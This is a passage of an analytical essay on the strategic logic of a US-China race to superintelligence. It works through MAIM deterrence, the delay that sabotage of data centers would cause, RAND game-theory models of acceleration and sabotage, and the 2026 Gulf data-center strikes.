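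MIRI's author preferred to draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering enough computing power to train a leading model. Factories and large data centers are easier to find and stop in time than a new research method, so an early line raises *a* in the leader's condition. It also lowers *R*, because a leader that gives up the chips gives up many of the benefits of ordinary AI along with the dangerous projects. An early line is therefore easier to enforce but harder for the leader to accept, so sabotage has to be more reliable or more punishing to compensate.

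### Means and will

Hendrycks and Khoja argued that states already have the means to sabotage AI projects. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers so large and hot that they are difficult to bury. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI's author replied that engineers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good copy of the model if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to spread among different kinds of machines with different owners, who could switch the machines off when they noticed the worm.

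The RAND researchers thought the main threat was not credible, partly because no intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. They also noticed that a leading state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first, so MAIM gives a state that has decided to race a reason to hurry.

Even a state with effective weapons may not dare to use them. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cited similar warnings by American generals to argue that an ambiguous threat can deter. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if that threat protects the power grid,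 it may also protect American data centers, which suggests that the leader could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. A saboteur would have to keep the damage below a level that nobody has specified.

Wildeford and Delaney also thought attitudes would have to change greatly before governments treated a large training run as an act of war and a missile attack on a data center as a legitimate reply. Hendrycks and Khoja expected attitudes to change once governments understood the danger. They pointed out that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

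Signs of such a change appeared in 2026. When Iran retaliated for the American and Israeli attack in February, its missiles and drones struck three Amazon sites in the Middle East, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The war was already under way, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether any state would start a war with a nuclear power over AI.

A more direct sign came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, whose report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. At an event in September, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, urged American agencies to work out what they would need to know before taking extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), the options he discussed ranged from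 diplomacy and cyber operations to physical attacks on Chinese data centers. Stokes acknowledged that such measures could lead to full-scale war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's Global Times, responded publicly that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and strike back at American bases and the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the government, and he said he aimed to deter an attack. But if Chinese leaders think as he does, the most extreme measures would be very dangerous for the United States.

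### Staying vulnerable on purpose

MAIM can be stable only if each state can see the other's projects and sabotage them. Its supporters therefore advise governments not to protect their data centers too well. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if states harden their projects against cyberattacks, missiles may be the only threat they have left. This would remove the two methods that the trailing state is willing to use in the earlier table. Delaney suggested that governments that favor MAIM build data centers far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

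The leader may not want to cooperate. Wildeford and Delaney described the alternative, in which the United States protects and conceals its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They called this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. It would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

The RAND researchers wanted protection because they feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would search for signs of a breakthrough and be ready to attack even if it had misread them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argued that Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the readiness to strike first a permanent policy. He proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each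 other's AI programs, monitor those programs closely, keep their capabilities close, and make their own societies and data centers more resilient.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They argued that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without a published escalation ladder, and that a ladder at least gives them options short of war. They also rejected the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", which they thought fitted the bid for dominance better. Their answer deals with the motive to attack, but it doesn't address the fact that when two states deliberately leave their data centers exposed, hasty attacks become easier as well as justified ones.

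Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one side mastery over the other, and his plan depends on this. If he is right, resilience does little harm and removes a temptation to attack. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, protecting the leader's data centers also protects its bid for dominance, and the trailing state loses its milder options when it most wants them. Hendrycks and Khoja expected a heavily protected and secretive race to end in panic. They meant MAIM to last for some years, until governments could replace it with limits that inspectors can verify, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is holding back has a reason to race ahead first.

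## What an attack could achieve

An attack may only delay the leader's project, because the leader can rebuild a wrecked data center and its researchers keep their knowledge. The calculations so far have mostly left out this possibility, assuming that an attack either stops the project or has no effect. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates that, by destroying computing power, the United States and China could delay each other's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if the attack comes in the last year of development.

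### How the model measures delay

The model begins with a target, such as the computing effort needed to train a superintelligence. It measures that effort in "effective" terms, which combine the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a task counts the same as twice as many chips. The model then divides a forecast of the world's chip supply between countries. China starts with about 14 percent of the total and has 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will partly close off China's imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. A separate forecast covers software, which improves more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. An attack removes chips from the forecast, and the delay is how much later the country reaches the target.

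| Scale of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the rival's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Existing computing power only | Very little delay |
| Small | Chip supply only | Longest delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both together | Not much longer at its peak, but later attacks still work |
| Large | Both, followed by most new computing power as it appears | Much longer delay |

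The first row is surprising because it covers attacks that destroy as much as 90 percent of a country's computing power, but growth explains it. Suppose the leader has one unit of computing power and its total triples every year. Losing 90 percent sets it back about two years on the day of the attack. If its suppliers still deliver the two units planned for the following year, then a year after the attack it has 2.1 units instead of 3 and is about four months behind. A year later it has 8.1 instead of 9 and is five weeks behind.

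Cutting off the supply of chips prevents this recovery, but it achieves little once the leader has installed most of the chips it needs. Because computing power has diminishing returns, an attack has to destroy most of the leader's chips to slow its research greatly. If the speed of research rose with the square root of computing power, losing half the chips would slow research by only 29 percent, while losing 99 percent would slow it by 90 percent. To keep research that slow, the attacker would have to keep attacking for years, which would also make it much harder to negotiate an end to the war.

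The model assumes that the leader keeps racing regardless of the damage and that its government replaces any money that frightened investors withdraw. Without that government funding, the delay would be longer. The estimates also depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress that could be badly wrong. However, *Against racing to AGI* lends the general conclusion some independent support, arguing that it is implausible that sabotage could halt AI progress permanently because some advances do not depend on large concentrations of computing power.

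Another rule of thumb gives a similar figure. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and equates this with a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, an attack that permanently removed nine-tenths of American computing power would leave the two countries about level, but in the 2026 model the loss would not be permanent.

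### Pooling what survives

A government that has just lost most of its data centers may take over the rest. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of the surviving computing power, and of everything built later, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for AI research. This response nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After some attacks on chip supply alone, the leading project ends up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

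Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company has a quarter of its country's computing power and spends 60 percent of that on research, which is 15 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 80 percent of the country's computing power. If the government gives the company nine-tenths of what is left, all for research, the company has 18 percent of the original total for research, more than it had before. The attack would have to destroy over 83 percent of the country's computing power to leave the company with less for research than it started with.

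This overstates the benefit to the leader if its government would soon have pooled the country's computing power anyway. The model makes that plausible, since the fear of a rival that would motivate an attack would also motivate a government takeover. But if the leader would otherwise have let several companies compete and sell their services, an attack could produce the concentrated national project that the trailing state most feared.

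### Why China would find an attack harder

In most models of the race, China is the trailing state and so has the stronger motive to attack. But the 2026 model suggests that China is also less able to do so. The United States has far more computing power, spread over more sites, and China would have to attack dozens of them to disable enough of it. China's armed forces are also less able than America's to operate far from home.

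The two countries also share suppliers. China relies heavily on imported Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so an attack on the American chip supply would also reduce China's. If the United States retaliated in the same way, China would lose part of a much smaller stock and could end up further behind. The United States would find such an attack easier, but while it leads, it has less reason to attack unless it wants to keep a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash thought an attack by a leader for that purpose was the more likely case.

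### The attack condition when the attack only causes delay

The original attack condition multiplied the leader's chance of domination by the chance that an attack stops the project. For an attack that only causes delay, what matters is how far the attack lowers the chance of domination. Let *u*₀ be that chance if the trailing state waits and *u*₁ the chance if it attacks, allowing for the possibility that the attack fails. The trailing state attacks if

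(*u*₀ − *u*₁) × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the trailing state would lose 100 if it were dominated, and an attack cuts the chance of that from 0.5 to 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20. An attack with a 60 percent chance of ending the project for good would cut the chance to 0.2, for a gain of 30. Either attack would be worthwhile if the attacker lost less than 20 by carrying it out, but neither gain would justify the missile attack in the earlier examples, which involved a loss of 60.

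A two-year delay would not necessarily lower *u*. The trailing state has to do something useful with the time, such as catching up, strengthening its nuclear forces or negotiating limits. If it is only about three months behind, as the comparison of public models suggests, a one-year delay would put it well in front and give its rival a motive to attack. If its real disadvantage is in computing power, it may still be behind when the delay ends.

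The leader's response can turn the trailing state's gain into a loss. If the leader pooled its computing power, its chance of domination might return to 0.45. If it also retaliated against the trailing state's data centers, the trailing state would be less able to use the delay, and the leader's chance might rise to 0.6. An attack could also make domination worse for the trailing state, because a leader that might have treated it generously will be less inclined to do so after losing part of its industry to a surprise attack. If *L*₁ is the loss from being dominated after an attack, the gain from attacking becomes *u*₀ × *L* − *u*₁ × *L*₁.

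| What follows the attack | *u*₁ | Loss from domination | Gain, before subtracting *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with no response | 0.3 | 100 | 20 |
| Leader pools its computing power | 0.45 | 100 | 5 |
| Leader pools and also damages the rival's AI program | 0.6 | 100 | −10 |
| Delay, but a leader that later seeks revenge | 0.3 | 170 | −1 |

When the gain is negative, the trailing state should not attack even if attacking has no other downside. Its chance of escaping blame is therefore worth more here than in the original condition, because a leader that does not know who attacked it can still pool its computing power but cannot punish the attacker.

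Hu Xijin's call for retaliation also included American data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, according to 蕃新聞. Threats of milder penalties might be more credible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a foreign state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals its models. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret internal policy and a shorter public one that is deliberately less specific. Sanctions would raise *k* only modestly, but that might be enough if the leader could also limit the delay.

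A trailing state that mainly fears an AI disaster might hope that an attack would give safety researchers extra years to learn how to control advanced AI. According to the discussion of the 2026 model's results, the leader would instead move its work to protected sites, put it under military or intelligence control, and give priority to whatever could defeat the new threat. The attack would then delay the project but perhaps make it more dangerous.

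### Early attacks and late evidence

In Bas and Coe's models, a state willing to attack often waits, because an attack just before its rival succeeds works as well as one years earlier. An attack on computing power, however, causes the longest delay and requires destroying fewer sites if it comes early, when the trailing state has the least evidence that the leader is close to anything decisive. The effect of cutting the supply of chips levels off at about the time powerful models begin to provide that evidence.

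Suppose the trailing state is unsure whether the leader's project could ever lead to domination. Its gain from attacking is the probability that the project could, times the amount by which an attack would then reduce the chance of domination, times *L*, which is again 100.

| Time of attack | Cut in the chance of domination if the danger is real | Chance that the danger is real | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
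| Early | 0.40 | 20% | 8 |
| Midway | 0.25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Last year | 0.10 | 90% | 9 |

If the trailing state's loss from attacking is 10, it attacks midway or not at all. If the loss is 20, it never attacks, although a government that knew what was coming would have gained well over 20 from an early attack. Better intelligence could therefore bring the attack forward. If spies inside a laboratory convinced the trailing state early that the danger was 60 percent likely, the gain from an early attack would be 24.

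A state that would rather respond without force faces the same time pressure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which combines a model of AI takeoff with a two-state game, shows that growth in computing power shortens the time a state has to respond to what its inspectors find. A government that takes a year to agree on sanctions may therefore act too late even if it discovers a violation promptly.

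### How much delay is enough?

Whether a delay prevents domination also depends on how long the leader needs to exploit its lead. In another model, designed for contests between advanced AI systems, the outcome depends on three lengths of time. The attack time is how long a side needs to defeat its rival once it has the necessary AI. The defense time is how long a side with such AI needs to make itself safe. The lag is how much later the trailing state gets its AI.

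The leader can start its attack at once, while the trailing state can start its defense only after the lag. The leader's attack therefore succeeds if

attack time < defense time + lag.

Suppose that an attack takes 12 months and a defense 9.

| Lag | Leader's attack is ready | Trailing state's defense is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 21 | Leader dominates |
| 6 months | Month 12 | Month 15 | Leader dominates |
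| 2 months | Month 12 | Month 11 | Defense holds |

With these figures, the trailing state is safe if it is less than three months behind. If it starts 12 months behind, delaying the leader by six months is not enough to protect it, but delaying the leader by ten months is, even though the leader still finishes first. The delay of one to five years estimated in 2026 would be more than enough if the leader could not offset it. But if an attack took the leader six months and a defense took the trailing state nine, the leader would win with any lead, and the trailing state would be safe only if the delay put it ahead or it found other protection.

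In one version of the model, the trailing state can also attack. It succeeds only if the attack time plus the lag is less than the defense time. Under those conditions the leader can also win by attacking, and sooner. A trailing state that prioritizes attack over defense also leaves itself exposed to an attack by the leader. Its best opportunity is therefore before the leader has its decisive AI, and the 2026 delay model covers this kind of attack.

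One critic expected more realistic versions of the model to favor the leader even more, because the leader could use its extra information and resources in more ways than a single choice between attack and defense. Another noted that the model leaves out bargaining, which could spare both sides the losses of fighting. The model is still useful because estimates of delay alone don't show what an attack would achieve. A year's delay may be decisive or worthless depending on how quickly the leader could use its advantage, which nobody has measured because the AI does not yet exist.

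### The Gulf strikes and a proposal for strikes on China

On March 1, 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The damage caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates, part of the Stargate project to build computing facilities for AI, but did not carry out the threat.

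The strikes support the assumption that a state can damage expensive computing facilities with fairly cheap weapons. They do not test the estimates of delay, because interrupting cloud services in one region is very different from the loss of most of a country's computing power. Iran had no nuclear weapons and hit sites outside the United States. A Chinese government considering an attack on the American mainland would face a much higher *k*.

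In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes proposes that the United States plan for strikes on Chinese data centers. He recommends that Washington rehearse the decision, working out when it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project and how. The United States leads today, but Stokes wants it to prepare for a surprise Chinese breakthrough that would make it the trailing state.

On the 2026 delay model's figures, the United States would be better placed than China to carry out such an attack, because China has less computing power and would struggle to replace what it lost. But if China overtook the United States with about a tenth of the world's computing power, its advantage would probably come from a better method, which it would still have after losing its data centers. The United States could then close more of the gap by copying that method than by attacking. Stokes also advises the United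 States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Two of the report's other findings weaken the case for attacking. It argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If that lowers *u*₀ from 0.5 to 0.2 and an attack still removes two-fifths of the danger, the gain falls from 20 to 8. The report also warns that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case Washington would have no clear signal that it was time to intervene.

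William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers because China might use them for AGI. His objection concerns the risk of war between two nuclear powers, which is part of *k*. The uncertainty about how China would use the data centers matters as much, because a strike early enough to cause a long delay would have to rest on a guess about what they were for.

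## RAND's models of acceleration, sabotage and first strikes

A trailing state that decides not to attack still has to choose how fast to develop its own AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models only that choice, for two countries that start even and cannot attack or sabotage each other. In 2026, Philip Root modeled sabotage, new weapons and first strikes for RAND.

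### When accelerating pays

In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated strategy without knowing the other's choice. A country that accelerates shifts resources from reducing risks to developing AGI faster. In the model, exactly one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, so a country that chooses the baseline still tries to build it, but more carefully.

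| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first |
| *B* | Payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later |
| *x* | Chance that a baseline country finishes first against an accelerating one (less than one half) |
| *c* | Loss to each country from the extra danger if either accelerates |

If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let *m* = (*A* + *B*)/2, each country's expected payoff from an even race before any loss. Let *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a country gains, and its rival loses, from the change in odds when it accelerates alone. The table lists Country 1's expected payoff first.

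| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | *m*, *m* | *m* − *g* − *c*, *m* + *g* − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | *m* + *g* − *c*, *m* − *g* − *c* | *m* − *c*, *m* − *c* |

Suppose Country 2 stays at the baseline. By accelerating, Country 1 raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − *x*, which is worth *g* to it, but it also brings the loss *c* on both countries. It accelerates if *g* is greater than *c*, or in full, if

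(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If Country 2 accelerates instead, both countries suffer *c* whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 can then improve its chances by accelerating without adding to that loss, so it always does. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is the larger side of the inequality, the game is what the report calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one with both countries at the baseline and one with both accelerating, and both countries prefer the first.

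For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 percent, accelerating is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, so the boundary between the two games is at *c* = 20.

| Payoff to a country | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

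If a disaster would lower each country's payoff by 1,000, accelerating only has to raise the risk of one by 2 percentage points to reach the line. The line also depends on *B*, the payoff for coming second. If *B* rose from 20 to 70, accelerating would be worth only 7.5, and even the smaller *c* would produce a coordination game.

A coordination game can still end in a race if the countries don't trust each other. With *c* at 30, a country that stays at the baseline gains 10 if its rival does the same and loses 20 if its rival accelerates, so it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. In general, the required confidence is the value of accelerating divided by *c*, so inspectors can provide less assurance when the race is more dangerous. At a *c* of 100, the required confidence would be only 20 percent.

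When *c* is 30, letting one country choose first, in full view of its rival, would solve the problem. The first country would choose the baseline, and its rival would follow because 60 is better than 50. When *c* is 10, the rival would respond to restraint by accelerating, so the first country would accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues rightly center their advice on verification, but verification can make cooperation work only when the danger is already great enough to put the countries in the second game.

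The model oddly assumes that both countries suffer *c* if either accelerates, even when the careful one finishes first. This makes sense if the danger is a war brought on by the race, but it makes less sense if the danger is an AI that escapes control, since the careful country would then have built the safer AI. If the loss instead occurs only when an accelerating country wins, and the payoffs stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until *c* reaches about 27. When *c* is above 80, each country does better to stay at the baseline even if its rival accelerates, because joining in would make it certain that an accelerating country wins. Whether a country should always answer acceleration with acceleration therefore depends on what kind of disaster it fears.

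### Returns earned before AGI arrives

A second version of the model has many rounds. In each one, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets *C* if both are at the baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs from the first version and the game ends.

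If each country must choose one strategy and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *F*).

The left side is the net benefit of accelerating alone, as before. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the average number of rounds that pass before AGI arrives, so the right side is the ordinary returns a country gives up by accelerating. Suppose *c* is 10, *C* is 5 and *F* is 3.

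| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Average rounds of ordinary returns | Both stay at the baseline | One accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 65 | 73 |
| 10% | 9 | 105 | 97 |

The one-shot game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, but when the game is repeated, restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of AGI in each round falls below about 17 percent. This is because a country that expects AGI to take many years would lose more returns in the meantime by abandoning restraint.

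Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but this is true only if restraint has a higher payoff than acceleration while the countries wait. An accelerating country might instead earn more by releasing products sooner. If *F* is 7 instead of 3, a long wait makes cooperation harder. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country would get 113 by accelerating alone and 105 by cooperating, even with *c* at 30, which allows restraint in the one-shot game.

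### Punishing a country that accelerates

Countries can also change strategy in response to each other. In the "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Cooperation then holds if

*c* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The right side is what a cheater gains before its rival responds. The cheater's better chance of finishing first is multiplied by 1 − *p*, the probability that AGI arrives in that round, because it matters only if AGI arrives then. The left side is what the cheater loses by starting a race that continues until AGI arrives.

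Setting all the ordinary returns to zero and *c* to 10 isolates the effect of the punishment. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a cheater has a 10 percent chance of getting 70 and a 90 percent chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 50. Its expected payoff is 52, compared with 60 from cooperation. The threat of punishment therefore sustains restraint in a game that would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. It does so as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50 percent.

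This assumes that the rival notices the cheating after one round. If detection takes longer, the cheater has more chances to finish first before the punishment begins. With the same numbers, cooperation survives a delay of six rounds but not seven, because after seven rounds AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. An inspection system that is fast enough while AGI is distant could therefore be too slow later, even if it still detects cheating just as quickly.

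Cooperation can also fail if both countries know when AGI will become likely. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* the same in every round, although they suggest letting it change as technology advances. Suppose both countries know that in round 20 the chance of AGI will rise above 50 percent and the threat of punishment will stop working. Both will accelerate in that round. In round 19, neither can deter the other by threatening to start a race that will start anyway, so both accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to round 18 and every earlier round, so cooperation never begins. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can prevent this unraveling, and so can a *c* large enough to put the countries in a coordination game from the start.

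If AGI is very unlikely in any one round, the outcome depends almost entirely on the ordinary returns. If *C* is greater than *D*, two careful countries earn more while they wait than two racing ones, and the threat can keep a country from accelerating even if it would earn more by being the only one to accelerate. If *D* is greater, both governments have an ordinary economic reason to let the race continue.

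### From acceleration to sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The following payoffs have that structure, but they are illustrative and not Root's.

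| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Sabotage** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever its rival does, each country does better by sabotaging it, perhaps because it takes some of the rival's customers, so both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 6. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will keep both states from racing. In Root's game, sabotage is the harmful outcome both states would like to avoid, and a country has reason to sabotage its rival even if it doesn't fear being dominated.

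Root then added repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition made the countries more competitive and the contest less stable.

Wonder weapons increase the benefit of being ahead. In the illustrative game, suppose a country that sabotages a cooperative rival also gets such a weapon, which raises its own payoff from 7 to 12 and lowers its rival's by 5. If the game repeats and each country answers sabotage with permanent sabotage, the weapon makes that threat less effective. Cooperation holds without the weapon if countries value each round at least 20 percent as much as the one before, but with it they must value each round at least 60 percent as much, even if the weapon helps its owner only once.

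Repetition is the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it works only if the injured country can still retaliate. This could explain why repeated play helped in the model of Abraham and colleagues but made matters worse in Root's. Suppose a country that sabotages first leaves its rival unable to recover, so that it gets 7 in every later round and the rival gets 1. If it cooperated, it would get 6 in every round. It would then do better to sabotage however patient it is, and the longer the game lasts, the more it gains by striking early. Whether an AI race is like this depends on whether a country can catch up after being sabotaged. The 2026 estimates of delay suggest that the United States and China could usually rebuild after an attack on their computing power, although a rival might reach a decisive advantage before they finished.

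The possibility of a first strike gives each country another reason to fear its rival's progress, and preventive and pre-emptive motives can reinforce each other. If one country has reason to attack before its rival's weapon is ready, the rival has reason to expect that attack and strike first.

### When shared danger makes cooperation rational

Root's last extension adds accumulating dangers to both countries, including misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI whose goals conflict with its makers'. Root found that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation to keep AGI from spreading. In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, a large enough shared danger makes restraint an equilibrium, but racing remains the other equilibrium however large the danger is.

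That result changes if the danger grows with the number of countries taking risks, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but don't work out. Suppose each country that accelerates separately lowers both countries' payoffs by 30, with the other values as before. If its rival accelerates, a country now gets 10 by staying at the baseline and 0 by accelerating too. If its rival stays at the baseline, the country gets 60 by doing the same and 50 by accelerating. Staying at the baseline is now better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other. A government that believes its own acceleration adds substantially to the danger therefore has a reason to hold back even when it is behind.

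*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much bleaker, describing a "suicide region" in which each state expects to lose by deploying AGI but to lose more if its rival deploys first. Investment theory normally predicts that firms will delay a project when the technology is very uncertain. The paper suggests that the suicide region explains why the United States and China are speeding up instead. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave each side's incentives unchanged.

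The RAND model gives a similar result when *c* is 70. If both countries accelerate, each gets −10, but one that stopped alone would get −30, so neither stops. Both are worse off than if AGI had never been invented. Yet a pause could work, because if both were at the baseline, a country that broke the pause would cut its own payoff from 60 to 10. The two models differ mainly in what happens to the loser. *Strategic Preemption* gives the first state with an AGI it controls absolute dominance, whereas the RAND model gives the loser some of the benefits. If *B* fell from 20 to −300, accelerating would be worth 0.25 × 400 = 100, and a shared danger of 70 would no longer be enough to prevent a race.

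### What equal players leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. If the countries differ, the less cautious one can determine what both do. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting AI to wide use. Suppose that coming second is therefore worth 60 to China but only 20 to the United States, and that *c* is 15. Accelerating is then worth 20 to the United States, more than the loss of 15, so it accelerates whatever China does. Accelerating is worth only 10 to China, so it would hold back if the United States did. But once the United States accelerates, both countries suffer the loss whether or not China holds back, so China accelerates too. Persuading only the more cautious government of the danger would therefore not stop the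 race.

If China instead gained more from coming second than first, perhaps because it could copy the American system cheaply, it would stay at the baseline. The race would be no safer, however, because in this model both countries suffer the full loss even if only one accelerates.

The assumption of equal odds matters most for the decision to attack. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to each state, losing it is worth −100 and the present balance is worth 0. If the states are level, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0 from letting the race run. Neither would accept any loss to carry out an attack that only restored the present balance. A trailing state with a 10 percent chance of winning expects −80. An attack with a 60 percent chance of restoring the balance would raise that to −32, a gain of 48, so the state would attack if doing so meant a loss of 20, but not if it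 meant a loss of 60.

The leader expects a payoff of 80 from the same race. If it had a 40 percent chance of keeping its advantage under attack, it would keep racing unless it expected the damage to exceed 32. The two states' expected payoffs still average 0, as they did when the states were level, but the trailing state now has a reason to attack and the leader has a reason to risk being attacked.

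Burdette and Demelash consider the expected shift in power the main influence on preventive war. A model of equal players leaves this out, because neither state can expect to lose ground to the other. Such a model can explain why both states might race when they would prefer to slow down, but to explain why one would attack while the other keeps racing, a model has to specify who is behind and by how much.

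## Why near-parity can make racing more tempting

A trailing state has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win the race, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a close race is dangerous. The paper considers three ways the United States might race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war with a nuclear-armed rival. The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman thought the project would be too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it had a good chance of winning, which would require a close race. Both countries would then put almost everything into speed, and the leader would have no spare months for safety work.

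A parity agreement reassures the trailing state that nobody is about to dominate it, but it also leaves each state able to gain a decisive advantage with a short burst of faster development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward unless they had very strong evidence of danger.

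### When to stop advancing

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how a close race affects the decision to stop. They model two competing firms, but note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Each firm advances at the same speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's earnings rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Each advance also risks a disaster that would ruin both firms, and the risk grows as the leading technology improves. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep what they have built.

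In one example, a firm keeps advancing as long as the proportional gain from doing so is greater than the risk. When the firms are level, that gain is β + γ/2, where β is the growth in the technology's own value and γ measures how much a firm's share of the profits depends on being ahead. In the table, β is 0.3. The risk starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4.

| Situation | How far the technology advances | Chance of disaster on the way |
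|---|---|---|
| Being ahead makes no difference (γ = 0) | 1.0 | 22% |
| Being ahead matters (γ = 1), but the rival never got started | 1.9 | 44% |
| Being ahead matters (γ = 1), and the firms are level | 3.5 | 78% |

A firm far ahead of its rival already has most of the profits, so it has less to gain from another step and stops sooner. Two evenly matched firms both continue until disaster is much more likely. The numbers are illustrative, but the order of the last two rows follows from the assumption that each firm's share depends on its relative position.

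### Pausing or racing at a 15 percent risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled the same choice for two states that decide simultaneously whether to race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it wins. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which makes its AI safe but slows the state down. The result depends on four variables.

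| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap, which is 0 when the states are level |
| *W* | The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| *C* | The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, where a safe victory is worth 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty |

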